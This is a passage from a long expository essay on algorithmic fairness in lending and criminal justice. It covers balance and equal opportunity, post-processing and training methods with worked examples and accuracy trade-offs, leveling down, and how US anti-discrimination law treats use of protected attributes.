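The answer changes if, for example, loan officers hold missed payments against disadvantaged applicants in particular. Zhang and colleagues offer ways to check how sensitive the results are to such violations. Deciding what people deserve is harder. They point out that a coin toss would also satisfy the condition that equally qualified people have the same chance, so that condition alone does not define what people deserve. If low income is a result of discrimination, a rule based on income may be faithful and still not give people what they deserve.

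The proposal also does without balance. The recommended rule uses calibrated estimates of each person's chance of deserving approval, so a single threshold will usually produce unequal error rates if qualifications differ between groups. Zhang and colleagues give defenders of a single threshold a better target to predict, but defenders of balance would still object to the result.

### Whether an algorithm can be fair at all

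All of these proposals assume that one can judge a decision rule by comparing its results across groups. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the organization, the officials who use the algorithm and the people affected. He describes co-writing an earlier textbook on fairness in machine learning as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment".

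Part of his argument is that an algorithm's statistics show little about what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than black ones, for a reason that no analysis of the scores alone could have revealed. Megan Stevenson found that the gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties had eased their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties, not because the scores were more racially biased than judges' own discretion. Within each county, releases increased similarly for the two groups.

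Comparing groups can also distract from worse problems. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still have jailed people for crimes they had not committed, and defendants would still have struggled to challenge their scores. A useless tool could also pass a test for balance, as random choices do. Companies advertise that their hiring software has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether it predicts job performance. One video tool scored the same applicant much higher when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

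Narayanan wants researchers to study and redesign what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies. This includes asking who sets an algorithm's goals, how people can appeal its decisions, and when officials should overrule them. He thinks the public should decide through democratic politics how far a company or agency must go to correct past injustice, because no fairness definition can settle that question.

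The best reply is to make weaker claims for the statistics. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, argues that the main problems with fairness criteria come from treating them as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness, when they are better understood as evidence of bias. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) similarly treats differences between groups as signs of possible structural injustice. Narayanan largely agrees. His textbook calls equal error rates meaningful only as a diagnostic that might reveal discrimination in the wider system, never as a constraint to satisfy.

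Balance can also apply to the decisions people make using an algorithm. In Kentucky, an auditor could compare judges' decisions across the state instead of the scores. That comparison could reveal the unequal benefit, though not its cause. Narayanan's objection is therefore strongest against companies that audit only their software, and weaker against balance as a test of an institution's final decisions.

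### Perfect prediction in an unequal society

Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage of balance that perfect prediction always satisfies it. Green (2022) sees this as part of the problem in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. Police in Broward County rearrested a larger share of black defendants than of white ones, so a tool that correctly predicted every rearrest would still mark black defendants for jail more often. Green argues that the difference in risk results from past and present discrimination, and that the tool would in effect punish black communities for conditions that others imposed on them. He thinks biased policing accounts for only part of the difference, so better data on crime would not resolve his objection.

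Green calls the usual approach formal fairness, because it covers only how an institution treats people at the moment of decision. He proposes replacing it with substantive fairness, which aims to reduce social hierarchies through two kinds of reform. One reduces the differences between groups before anyone reaches court, through better access to education, welfare and housing. The other makes the decision less harmful, such as by giving high-risk defendants support instead of jailing them. Green reports that several jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies, with no observed increase in reoffending.

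Green describes these reforms as an escape from the conflict between balance and calibration. The first would remove the conflict if it made base rates equal. The second leaves the mathematical conflict in place but makes the decision matter less. He still allows formal methods where group differences do not reflect social hierarchy and the decision does not worsen one, but he expects few important decisions to meet these conditions.

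Defenders of formal criteria answer that using algorithms forces a court to state its trade-offs, such as how much crime it will accept to detain fewer people. Green replies that this clarifies only the trade-offs between options included in the model, usually release and detention. Hinsch (2026) offers a stronger defense in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, distinguishing the fairness of a procedure from the justice of how society distributes advantages and arguing that a single formal criterion is enough for procedural fairness. On this view, a court can treat defendants fairly in an unjust society, and the injustice is a reason to change housing or sentencing policy, not to call the procedure discriminatory.

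This distinction is useful because courts usually cannot change housing policy and must decide whom to release in the meantime. It is less convincing when the same government controls both housing policy and release decisions. A legislature choosing between adopting a better risk tool and ending detention for minor charges cannot justify the tool just by showing that its error rates are equal.

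## How a rule is made balanced and what accuracy it costs

A bank that requires balance usually starts with a model that isn't balanced. It can adjust the model's decisions afterward, train the model differently, or remove information about group membership from the model. Each approach usually makes the decisions somewhat less accurate, often for people in the group whose outcomes the original model predicted better.

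### Moving two groups to the same point

The best-known method, from Hardt and colleagues, changes some of a finished model's decisions at random. Suppose a model recommends which loan applicants to approve, and half the applicants in each of two groups would repay. In group 1, it recommends approving 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. In group 2, the figures are 70% and 30%.

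The bank first plots each group with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. Group 1 is at (0.2, 0.8) and group 2 is at (0.3, 0.7). A rule is balanced when both groups are at the same point.

The bank then works out which points it can reach for each group. It can follow the recommendations, do the opposite, approve everyone or refuse everyone. For group 1, these policies give the points (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2), (1, 1) and (0, 0). By choosing among the policies at random for each applicant, the bank can reach any point in the four-sided shape with those corners, and no others if it knows only the recommendation and the group. Group 2's shape is narrower, with corners at (0.3, 0.7), (0.7, 0.3), (1, 1) and (0, 0).

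Balanced rules correspond to the points that the two shapes share. Here group 2's shape fits inside group 1's, so the bank can choose any point in group 2's shape. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the cheapest balanced rule is at (0.3, 0.7), where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most.

Group 2 is already there. To move group 1, the bank reverses one sixth of its recommendations at random:

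false positive rate = 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.3

true positive rate = 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7

With 120 applicants in group 1, the bank reverses 20 recommendations, of which on average 16 were right and 4 were wrong. The number of mistakes rises from 24 to 36, so group 1's error rate goes from 20% to 30%. Group 2's error rate stays at 30%.

For two groups, the four unknowns in the general problem are the chances of approval after each recommendation in each group. The cost and the balance conditions are linear in these unknowns, so a computer can solve the problem easily. The bank needs only the counts of applicants by group, recommendation and outcome.

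### Cut-offs for scores

A score gives the bank more options than a yes-or-no recommendation, because each cut-off produces its own pair of error rates. Plotting the pairs for all cut-offs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from (0, 0), where the cut-off is so high that nobody qualifies, to (1, 1), where everybody does. The more accurate the score, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

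Each group has its own curve. If the curves cross at a useful point, the bank can balance its decisions by giving each group the cut-off for that point. Often they cross only at the two ends, or at a point where the bank would make too many costly mistakes. The bank then needs a lottery in at least one group. In that group, it approves everyone above an upper cut-off, refuses everyone below a lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability. The result is a point on the straight line between the two cut-offs' points, usually below the group's curve. The best balanced rules therefore lie on whichever group's curve is lowest at each false positive rate.

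Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so the bank can meet it without a lottery if the score is fine-grained enough for each group's curve to have no jumps. A horizontal line at the chosen rate then crosses every group's curve, and each group gets the cut-off at its own crossing. With only the yes-or-no recommendations above, the bank would still have to refuse one in eight of group 1's recommended applicants at random to lower that group's true positive rate from 80% to 70%.

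Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend this result to every criterion that compares a single rate across groups, and to rules that satisfy the criterion only partly. The proof adapts the swapping argument for a single threshold. If a group's rule is not a cut-off, the lender can increase its profit by shifting approvals between people with different chances of repaying, in proportions that leave the compared rate unchanged. For some criteria, though, the best rule may approve people below a cut-off instead of above it. A lender that must equalize repayment rates among approved applicants might do this in one group to lower that group's rate. Balance compares two rates, so the theorem does not cover it, and lotteries may be necessary.

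The theorem applies no matter how an institution builds its rule. In one of the paper's examples, a model that was never given the protected attribute still learned to apply different cut-offs to different groups. An institution that avoids explicit group cut-offs may therefore still produce their effect, although the law may treat explicit and implicit ones differently.

Adjusting a score after training can be as good as training a new model. If the score is the best possible estimate of repayment from all the features, including the group, Hardt and colleagues prove that no balanced rule based on those features beats the best balanced rule derived from the score and the group. A score close to this ideal one gives a rule that is nearly as good. Suppose that, for every group, outcome and cut-off, the share of people above the cut-off differs by at most d between the bank's score and the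 ideal one. If the loss from any mistake is at most 1, the adjusted rule's average loss is at most 2√2·d higher than the ideal balanced rule's, or about 0.03 higher when d is 1%.

The adjustment also needs only aggregate data, which helps when privacy rules limit access to individual records. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared fairness methods on models trained with artificial records, generated to protect the privacy of people in the original data. Adjustments after training were the most reliable. On several datasets, the equalized-odds adjustment greatly reduced the gaps between groups and kept performance close to the unadjusted model's. The version designed to preserve calibration as well gave the most erratic results.

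### What a lender would lose

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of balance using the credit scores described earlier, with borrowers grouped as Asian, black, Hispanic or white. Their lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers at a given score do not default, so lending to someone who defaults costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would not have defaulted. For each of five rules, they found the most profitable version.

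| Rule | Cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One for each race, with no fairness condition | 100% |
| Single cut-off | The same for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One for each race | 92.8% |
| Balance | Two for each race, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One for each race | 69.8% |

Balance costs the lender almost 20% of its profit, compared with about 7% for equal opportunity. The scores predict default best for white borrowers. Equal opportunity lets the lender use this extra accuracy to avoid white borrowers who would default, but balance does not, because it also requires equal false positive rates. Balance also makes the lender more cautious, so in every group, people who would not default find it slightly harder to get a loan than under equal opportunity.

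Demographic parity reduces accuracy the most. It also reverses the disadvantage that black borrowers face under a single cut-off, so black borrowers who would not default qualify more easily than their counterparts in other groups.

These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The study counted a default on any of a person's accounts. By that measure, 18% of people at the usual cut-off defaulted, but only about 2% would default on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it makes the difference between balance and equal opportunity easier to see. The results also depend on the break-even rate, and a more accurate score would reduce the loss.

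### Leveling down

In the two-group example, balance makes the decisions for group 1 worse without improving those for group 2. Philosophers call this leveling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that it is common in fairness methods and rarely justified. They are concerned with losses that don't help the other group, unlike those that arise when, for example, a bank has a fixed number of loans to distribute.

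Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers can first relabel as high-risk some Black patients whose risk is uncertain. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans, and at some point further relabeling produces too many false alarms. If a gap in missed cases remains, the designers can close it only by relabeling some white patients as low-risk. More white patients then go without the care they need, and no Black patient benefits.

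Fairness methods tend to do this because they select the most accurate model that satisfies an equality. Changing decisions in uncertain cases reduces accuracy least, and both groups have such cases, so the most accurate way to close a gap is usually to raise the rate in one group and lower it in the other. The loan example shows the same tendency to lower rates. The table assumes the two groups are equally large.

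| | Group 1, false / true positive rate | Group 2, false / true positive rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recommendations | 20% / 80% | 30% / 70% | 25% |
| Best balanced rule | 30% / 70% | 30% / 70% | 30% |
| Most accurate rule with equal opportunity | 17.5% / 70% | 30% / 70% | 26.9% |
| Equal opportunity by leveling up | 20% / 80% | 53.3% / 80% | 28.3% |

A bank that requires equal opportunity and otherwise maximizes accuracy chooses the third rule, which helps nobody in group 2. The fourth rule keeps the model's recommendations for group 1 and approves a third of the group 2 applicants whom the model recommended refusing. It is less accurate than the third rule, but more people who would repay get loans.

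The effect can be more extreme when mistakes have unequal costs. Suppose that lending to a defaulter costs three times as much as refusing someone who would repay. An unconstrained bank would then follow the recommendations in group 1 and refuse everyone in group 2. The balanced rule with the lowest expected cost is to refuse everyone in both groups.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also found leveling down in ordinary use of two popular toolkits. They ran the introductory example from Fairlearn on the Adult income data, after allowing it to use more complex models. They equalized three different rates in turn, and each time the method raised the rate for one sex and lowered it for the other. A method from AI Fairness 360 did the same on German credit data. They cite a review by Zietlow and colleagues, which found that most fairness methods for image recognition reduced the gap in true positive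 rates by lowering the average rate in every group. Developers can miss such losses because they usually report only the gap.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group. If the bank had to approve at least 80% of the people who would repay in each group, it could use the fourth rule in the table. But that rule is far from balanced, since the bank would lend to 53% of the would-be defaulters in group 2 and 20% of those in group 1. Minimum rates serve a different goal from balance, and someone still has to decide how many bad loans or unnecessary scans are acceptable.

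Defenders of balance can reply with Hardt and colleagues' argument that the loss gives the bank a reason to predict better for group 2. This incentive can be strong even when the group is small. Suppose group 2 makes up 10% of applicants, and better data could reduce the model's error rate for that group from 30% to 20%. Without a fairness requirement, this would reduce the bank's overall error rate by 1 percentage point. Under balance, the bank could also stop reversing good decisions in group 1, so its overall error rate would fall by 10 points.

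The reply works only while predictions can still be improved. Hardt and colleagues advise investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting the decisions only when this is no longer an option. But by then the adjustment cannot encourage improvement, and group 1 still bears the loss. The incentive argument is therefore a better reason to announce a balance requirement in advance than to reverse decisions at random once the bank can no longer improve its predictions. In medicine, even a temporary loss is hard to defend, because patients would be harmed while the developers collected more data.

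### Building balance into training

A developer can also train a model to be balanced. One method trains an ordinary model, increases the weight of the training examples whose errors contribute most to the imbalance, and trains again. It then chooses at random among the resulting models for each decision. Another method trains a second model, called an adversary, to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions or internal calculations, while the first model learns to make those guesses fail.

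A penalty is simpler. The developer minimizes

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × imbalance

where λ runs from 0, which ignores balance, to 1, which ignores prediction. Xu measures the imbalance by conditional mutual information, the amount that a decision reveals about someone's group once the outcome is known. For each batch of training examples, the program sorts people by outcome, averages the predicted probabilities for each group, and measures how far these averages are from the average for everyone with that outcome. It also rescales the two terms so that neither dominates the updates to the model. In a test on occupation data, the penalty produced a much narrower range of useful models without this rescaling.

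Some developers instead reweight the training data so that the outcome and the group are unrelated. Each person with outcome y in group z receives the weight P(y)P(z)/P(y, z). Of the 200 applicants in the first example, 60 in one group and 30 in the other would repay. Repayers get a weight of 0.75 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, so each group counts as having 45 repayers. The model can then no longer improve its predictions merely by guessing an applicant's group.

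Whether reweighting produces balanced decisions depends on how the other features relate to the group. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained models to tell small handwritten digits from large ones after adding a band in one of two colors, which served as the groups. The color usually matched the right answer. Reweighting reduced the gap in error rates from 0.54 to 0.02 and raised accuracy from 72% to 88% on images where color and answer were unrelated. But when they added a second marker also related to the answer, a gap of 0.09 remained after reweighting. When the band's color depended on the answer and the group together, the gap was 0.55, and the model got almost every image in the worst group wrong.

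According to the analysis by Schrouff and colleagues, a penalty on dependence given the outcome should work in that last case, but not when there is a second marker. They also warn that developers can choose the wrong penalty, because the right one depends on how the data arose. If the outcome causes the features, as a digit determines what an image looks like, penalizing dependence given the outcome can remove the unwanted association without an unnecessary loss of accuracy. If the features cause the outcome, as the text of a review determines whether readers find it helpful, in their example it is better to penalize any dependence between prediction and group.

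### The frontier between balance and utility

Xu asks how well any model can predict the outcome at a given level of imbalance. Xu plots every predictor by its imbalance, I(a; z | y), and its utility, I(a; y), which measures how much the decision reveals about the outcome. The frontier is the highest utility possible at each level of imbalance.

A bank may do better by choosing between two predictors with a coin toss for each applicant. The coin is unrelated to the applicant, so if the bank records the result of the toss, the mixture's imbalance and utility are the averages of the two predictors' values, and the mixture lies on the straight line between their points. Mixing more predictors gives other points in the area that such lines cover, but two are enough to reach any point on its upper edge, where the best points lie, or to come as close as one likes. This edge is concave, so each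 further equal reduction in imbalance loses at least as much utility as the last.

Recording the toss matters because anyone who knows the result can examine the two predictors separately. If one favors group 1 and the other favors group 2, the biases no longer cancel. In the two-group loan example, the only balanced rules without a lottery are to approve everyone or no one, so Xu's frontier starts at zero utility. The rule that reverses one sixth of group 1's recommendations is balanced and has a utility of 0.08 (using natural logarithms), but only if the auditor does not know which recommendations the bank reversed. Lotteries whose results stay hidden can therefore do better than Xu's frontier.

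A perfect predictor is balanced, so balance does not always reduce utility. Xu proves that it must do so under three conditions. The features other than the group must be unrelated to the group among people with the same outcome, every outcome must be possible in every group, and knowing the group must improve prediction. The best balanced rule is then the best rule that ignores the group. The earlier example from Hardt and colleagues, in which a lender adds points for group membership, is such a case. Real features rarely meet the first condition exactly, and Xu leaves open when balance must reduce utility in general.

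The experiments on several datasets compared Xu's penalty with seven other ways of reducing imbalance. The table gives the penalty's best results under each of three limits on the gap in error rates. The first figure is accuracy when the program draws each decision at random according to the model's predicted probabilities. The second is the chance that a random person with the positive outcome scores higher than a random person without it, where guessing gives 0.5.

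| Dataset | Gap up to 0.01 | Gap up to 0.02 | Gap up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 83.0% / 0.88 | 86.5% / 0.91 | Not reported |
| Adult income | 68.0% / 0.79 | 69.6% / 0.79 | 71.3% / 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 54.6% / 0.70 | 56.0% / 0.70 | 56.5% / 0.70 |
| CelebA photographs | 54.5% / 0.89 | 71.0% / 0.91 | 77.4% / 0.92 |

As the imbalance approached zero, utility fell only slightly on Adult and COMPAS but sharply on the bank data. On CelebA, accuracy fell by 23 points although the ranking of people hardly changed, probably because the penalty pushed the predicted probabilities closer together.

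Accuracy alone overstates how well some rival methods performed. With a gap below 0.01, models trained against an adversary reached 72.5% accuracy on Adult and 88.1% on the bank data, higher than the penalty method on both. But none of them scored above 0.60 for ranking on Adult or above 0.52 on the bank data. These models probably predicted the more common outcome for almost everyone, which satisfies balance trivially and is accurate when that outcome is much more common.

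The penalty had less of an advantage when the program applied a cut-off instead of a lottery. On COMPAS, with a gap of up to 0.05, its accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing, while the best competing method reached 57.9%. On Adult, the penalty reached 79.1% within the same limit, barely more than the 79.0% that a model with no fairness method reached just by not using sex as an input.

Xu's test with 20 occupations and nine racial groups is weaker evidence of how much accuracy is lost by requiring balance, because the models were so inaccurate. The penalized model predicted the right occupation for 8.7% of people under the stricter limit on imbalance and 8.9% under the looser one, compared with 5% for guessing.

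### Removing the group from the model's representation

Many models convert a person's features into an internal summary, called a representation, and then make a prediction from it. If the representations of people with the same outcome have the same distribution in every group, any decision that depends only on the representation is balanced, for the same reason that any cut-off on a balanced score gives balanced decisions. Developers try to match these distributions during training, for example with an adversary or a penalty on differences between the groups' representations.

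A more common goal is to remove all information about the group, regardless of the outcome. Parikh and colleagues found on the Adult and Dutch data that this can widen the gap in error rates even as it equalizes selection rates. Their tests, published in September 2026, compared both approaches on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. For the results below, they widened the difference in base rates by removing half of the positive examples from one group, usually the one whose base rate was already lower. Each cell gives the gap in error rates, followed by the same ranking measure as in the previous table.

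| Task | Ordinary training | All group information removed | Group information removed given the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.28 / 0.89 | 0.40 / 0.79 | 0.08 / 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.31 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.89 |
| Crime in communities | 0.20 / 0.85 | 0.28 / 0.67 | 0.28 / 0.85 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.08 / 0.75 | 0.14 / 0.68 | 0.01 / 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 / 0.71 | 0.11 / 0.64 | 0.04 / 0.69 |
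| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.10 / 0.84 | 0.05 / 0.83 | 0.02 / 0.83 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.09 / 0.85 | 0.05 / 0.84 | 0.01 / 0.84 |

Removing all group information increased the gap on four of the seven tasks and made predictions much worse on the tabular data. Removing it only among people with the same outcome reduced the gap on six tasks and lowered ranking performance by at most 0.03. It did not reduce the gap on the crime data, where one group had fewer than 80 examples with one of the outcomes, too few to align reliably.

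On the X-rays, even the first approach reduced the gap, but it did not remove all the group information. Other models could still guess a patient's sex from the representation better than chance. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods also left some group information in place. Removing some of this information can stop a model from relying on it too heavily, but removing all of it would also discard signs of disease that are more common in one sex.

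The two approaches also behave differently when base rates change after training. Parikh and colleagues trained models on tabular data with equal base rates, then tested them on data with increasingly unequal rates. They kept the distribution of features the same within each combination of group and outcome. In models with all group information removed, the gap in selection rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19, so the models lost the property they were trained for. In models with group information removed given the outcome, the gap in error rates stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. This is useful to a hospital if a disease becomes more common in one group, as long as the disease looks the same as before.

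Aligning representations has drawbacks even when it produces balance. Suppose patients with a disease tend to be more seriously ill in one group than in another. To align the groups, the model has to represent some severe cases in the first group the same way as milder cases in the second, so a doctor can no longer infer severity from the representation in the same way for everyone. Alignment can also make the reliability of predictions differ more between groups. On the Adult dataset, the gap in how often positive predictions were right rose from 0.18 to 0.40.

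An institution that makes one yes-or-no decision needs equal error rates only at its own cut-off, so it can adjust its decisions without changing the representation. Aligning the representation makes more sense when many users will apply their own cut-offs to a model's scores.

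## Whether a decision may depend on the protected attribute

Balancing a decision rule requires knowing some people's groups. But a bank can use race or sex to check its error rates without using either to decide who gets a loan, and this distinction matters in both moral arguments and the law.

### Measuring, training and deciding

To measure each group's error rates, an auditor needs to know the group and outcome of each person in a sample of past applicants. The result affects loan decisions only if the bank then changes its rule. Every attempt at balance requires using the attribute this way, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the attempt worked.

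A developer can also use past applicants' groups to train a rule that does not use a new applicant's group. The penalties, adversaries, reweighting and aligned representations described in the previous section can all work this way. The adjustment by Hardt and colleagues cannot, because the bank has to know each new applicant's group to apply that group's own cut-offs or lottery.

| Method | Uses groups to build the rule | Uses a new applicant's group |
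|---|---|---|
| Comparing error rates in an audit | No | No |
| Reweighting, penalties and adversaries | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Aligning representations | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Group cut-offs and lotteries | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding some scores in one group | Yes | Yes |
| Calibrating scores separately for each group | Yes | Yes |

When scores are calibrated separately for each group, a loan officer can apply one cut-off to everybody without knowing anyone's group. The decision still depends on the group, because whoever calculated the scores used it.

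Whether a bank needs the protected attribute to decide depends on what else it knows. The bank that sorted applicants into four credit bands could balance its decisions by approving the top two bands, regardless of group. When the bank saw only whether applicants had a long credit history, it could balance its decisions without using the group only by giving everyone the same chance of approval.

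### Equal risks and unequal cut-offs

The main moral objection to group-specific cut-offs is that they can treat people who pose the same risk differently. Under the cut-offs that best equalize false positive rates in Broward County, a white defendant with a 20% risk would go to jail, while a black defendant with the same risk would go free. Race is the only thing about these two people that explains the difference, and the court would detain the white defendant because of how risk is spread among other white people.

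Defenders of balance can answer that the court is treating like cases alike, but by a different standard, because harmless people of both races now have the same chance of going to jail. However, a judge can see a defendant's estimated risk but not whether the defendant is harmless, so the judge can explain the decision to the defendant only by referring to a group average.

The objection is weaker if the estimates are wrong for one group. Suppose that in one group, 60% of defendants with an earlier arrest reoffend. Police arrest members of a second group for conduct they ignore in the first, so an earlier arrest is weaker evidence of risk in the second group, and only 40% of defendants with one reoffend. If each group has the same number of defendants with an earlier arrest, a tool that does not use group membership gives them all a 50% risk. A court with a 45% cut-off would detain them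 all, including those in the second group, whom it would have released if it had known their risk was 40%.

This happens in practice with sex. Women reoffend less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so a judge who treats equal scores alike is harsher on women. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore oppose a general ban on using protected attributes, although they defend a single cut-off. These views are consistent because a court can use sex to estimate risk and then apply the same cut-off to everyone. The argument from misread evidence supports group-specific predictions, but group-specific cut-offs need a further reason.

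A ban on using the attribute also does not remove its influence, because other features can stand in for it. The bank that looked only at credit history did not know any applicant's group, yet it approved creditworthy applicants from the second group half as often as those from the first. The second group's past lack of access to credit still counted against its members, and the bank could not correct for this without knowing which applicants belonged to that group.

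But letting a rule see the attribute doesn't always bring it closer to balance. Hardt and colleagues describe a lender that adds points for group membership, and its decisions would become balanced if the law made lenders ignore the group. The same law would prevent their lender that scores people on wealth alone from making the adjustment that balance requires. Someone who supports balance therefore has no general reason to favor or oppose a ban on using the attribute.

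### Using the attribute only in training

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argued that training a rule with the protected attribute but hiding it when decisions are made has worse effects than using it openly. Hiding the attribute seems to avoid the moral objection, since two applicants with the same other features get the same treatment whatever their group. The paper mainly studied methods that equalize selection rates.

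Their best-known example simulates 2,000 job candidates. The employer has always hired on experience alone, and women average 5 years of it, compared with 11 for men. Women also tend to have longer hair, which has never affected hiring. A method by Zafar and colleagues, which uses sex only in training, nearly equalized hiring rates by favoring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost the job because their hair was short, and several less experienced men with long hair gained one.

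Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. The program had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections in the data. They then trained one model normally and another with the method that hides sex. The second model rejected 43 applicants whom the first would have admitted. Five were women, whose interests or other features resembled those of male applicants.

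A rule that openly uses sex can be at least as accurate as any rule that does not use it but admits the same share of men and the same share of women. The rule that uses sex can admit the men most likely to succeed and the women most likely to succeed. Any other rule with the same two shares must, in at least one group, admit someone less likely to succeed in place of someone more likely. Swapping those two people would improve accuracy and leave both shares unchanged.

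In the admissions data, the ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The method that hides sex could raise this ratio to at most 77.6%. With a separate cut-off for each sex, Lipton and colleagues reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% if they gave up less than 1% of accuracy. The difference was larger in census data on income, where the ratio was 29% when the attribute was hidden and 53% with separate cut-offs.

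These results only partly cover balance, because the theory includes equal false positive rates but, according to Lipton and colleagues, does not directly apply to equal opportunity. One part of the argument still extends to any criterion. A bank that sees the group can always ignore it, so seeing it can't make the best available rule worse.

Hiding the group from a balanced rule can change who gets a loan, as the example of the bank that knows only credit histories shows. Suppose the bank also learns which side of town applicants live on. In the first group 80% live in the west, and in the second 80% live in the east. Within each group, where people live is unrelated to their credit history or repayment. The bank can then balance its decisions without knowing anyone's group. Among applicants with a long history, it approves everyone who lives in the east and two sevenths of those who live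 in the west. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 34% and a false positive rate of 17%, compared with 40% and 20% under the earlier rule that used the group itself. Members of the second group who have a long history but live in the west have a 29% chance of a loan, although they would have been certain of one under the group-based rule or with no fairness rule.

According to Lipton and colleagues, open use also has the advantage of preserving the order of people within a group, so a stronger candidate never loses to a weaker one of the same sex. Balance can remove this advantage because it sometimes requires a lottery within one group, in which the stronger of two applicants may be rejected.

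Later work has mostly supported the criticism. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, adds a concern about incentives. In the admissions case, the hidden-attribute rule favored applicants in fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. A woman who wanted to enter a male-dominated field would be disadvantaged, so the rule could reinforce the separation it was meant to offset. The criticism also fits Wilms and Heitz's example of a model that learned group cut-offs without seeing the attribute.

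However, the loss of accuracy from hiding the attribute can be small. The models that Parikh and colleagues trained for balance did not take the group as an input, yet they ranked people almost as well as ordinary models. These overall results do not show whether some members of a group lost out because they resembled members of the other, as the short-haired women did. A developer who hides the attribute should check for this too.

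### What American law allows

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks an adequate justification. An example from Claims Journal (2026) is requiring new employees to be recent college graduates, which excludes many older applicants. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991.

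Neither kind of discrimination is the same as a failure of balance. Disparate-impact cases usually begin by comparing selection rates, so an employer that hired at the balanced bank's rates, 38% of one group and 56% of the other, might have to show that its selection method was necessary for the job.

The law is strictest about using the attribute to decide. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on these grounds in any part of a credit transaction, so a lender that set a separate cut-off for each race would almost certainly break the law. Public bodies must also satisfy the Constitution, under which courts rarely accept racial classifications but are more tolerant of classifications by sex.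 In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let courts use COMPAS scores that took sex into account, because this made the scores more accurate.

Using the attribute to design a rule is more likely to survive in court. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld a police entrance exam whose designers had chosen its sections partly to reduce racial gaps in the results. The county gave every candidate the same exam and scored them all the same way. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' exam after seeing that too few minority candidates would be promoted. The two cases suggest that a developer is safer considering race while building a rule than changing the results afterward, but it is uncertain how courts would treat a trained model.

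Testing is lawful in principle, though lenders often lack the data. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids them to ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. It makes exceptions for mortgages, where lenders must collect some of this information, and for tests of a lender's own compliance. Auditors of other loans often have to guess applicants' race from their surnames and addresses.

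Hellman argues that the law permits algorithms to use race more than designers assume. American courts do not treat every use of a racial category as discrimination. For example, the government may ask about race in the census, and police may include it when they describe a suspect. Hellman would also permit some algorithms to use race, in particular to determine which other facts are informative. Suppose that frequent moves predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black ones. A tool that uses a defendant's race can count moves only for white defendants, and so predict more accurately for both groups.

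A court might disagree, because two defendants who had moved equally often and differed only in race would get different scores. Hellman can reply that the tool uses race to interpret the evidence correctly and then applies the same standard to everyone, but race still affects the score. She also wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions, so courts may now be less receptive to her argument. Nor does her argument support a lender that wants different cut-offs for people with the same predicted risk.

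### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, calls disparate-impact liability unlawful. It directs all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and rules that include it (Federal Register, 2025). The order cannot repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision. The law firm Hinshaw, in *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*, notes that workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and similar state laws. The order's effect therefore depends on whether the liability comes from a statute, a court or an agency.

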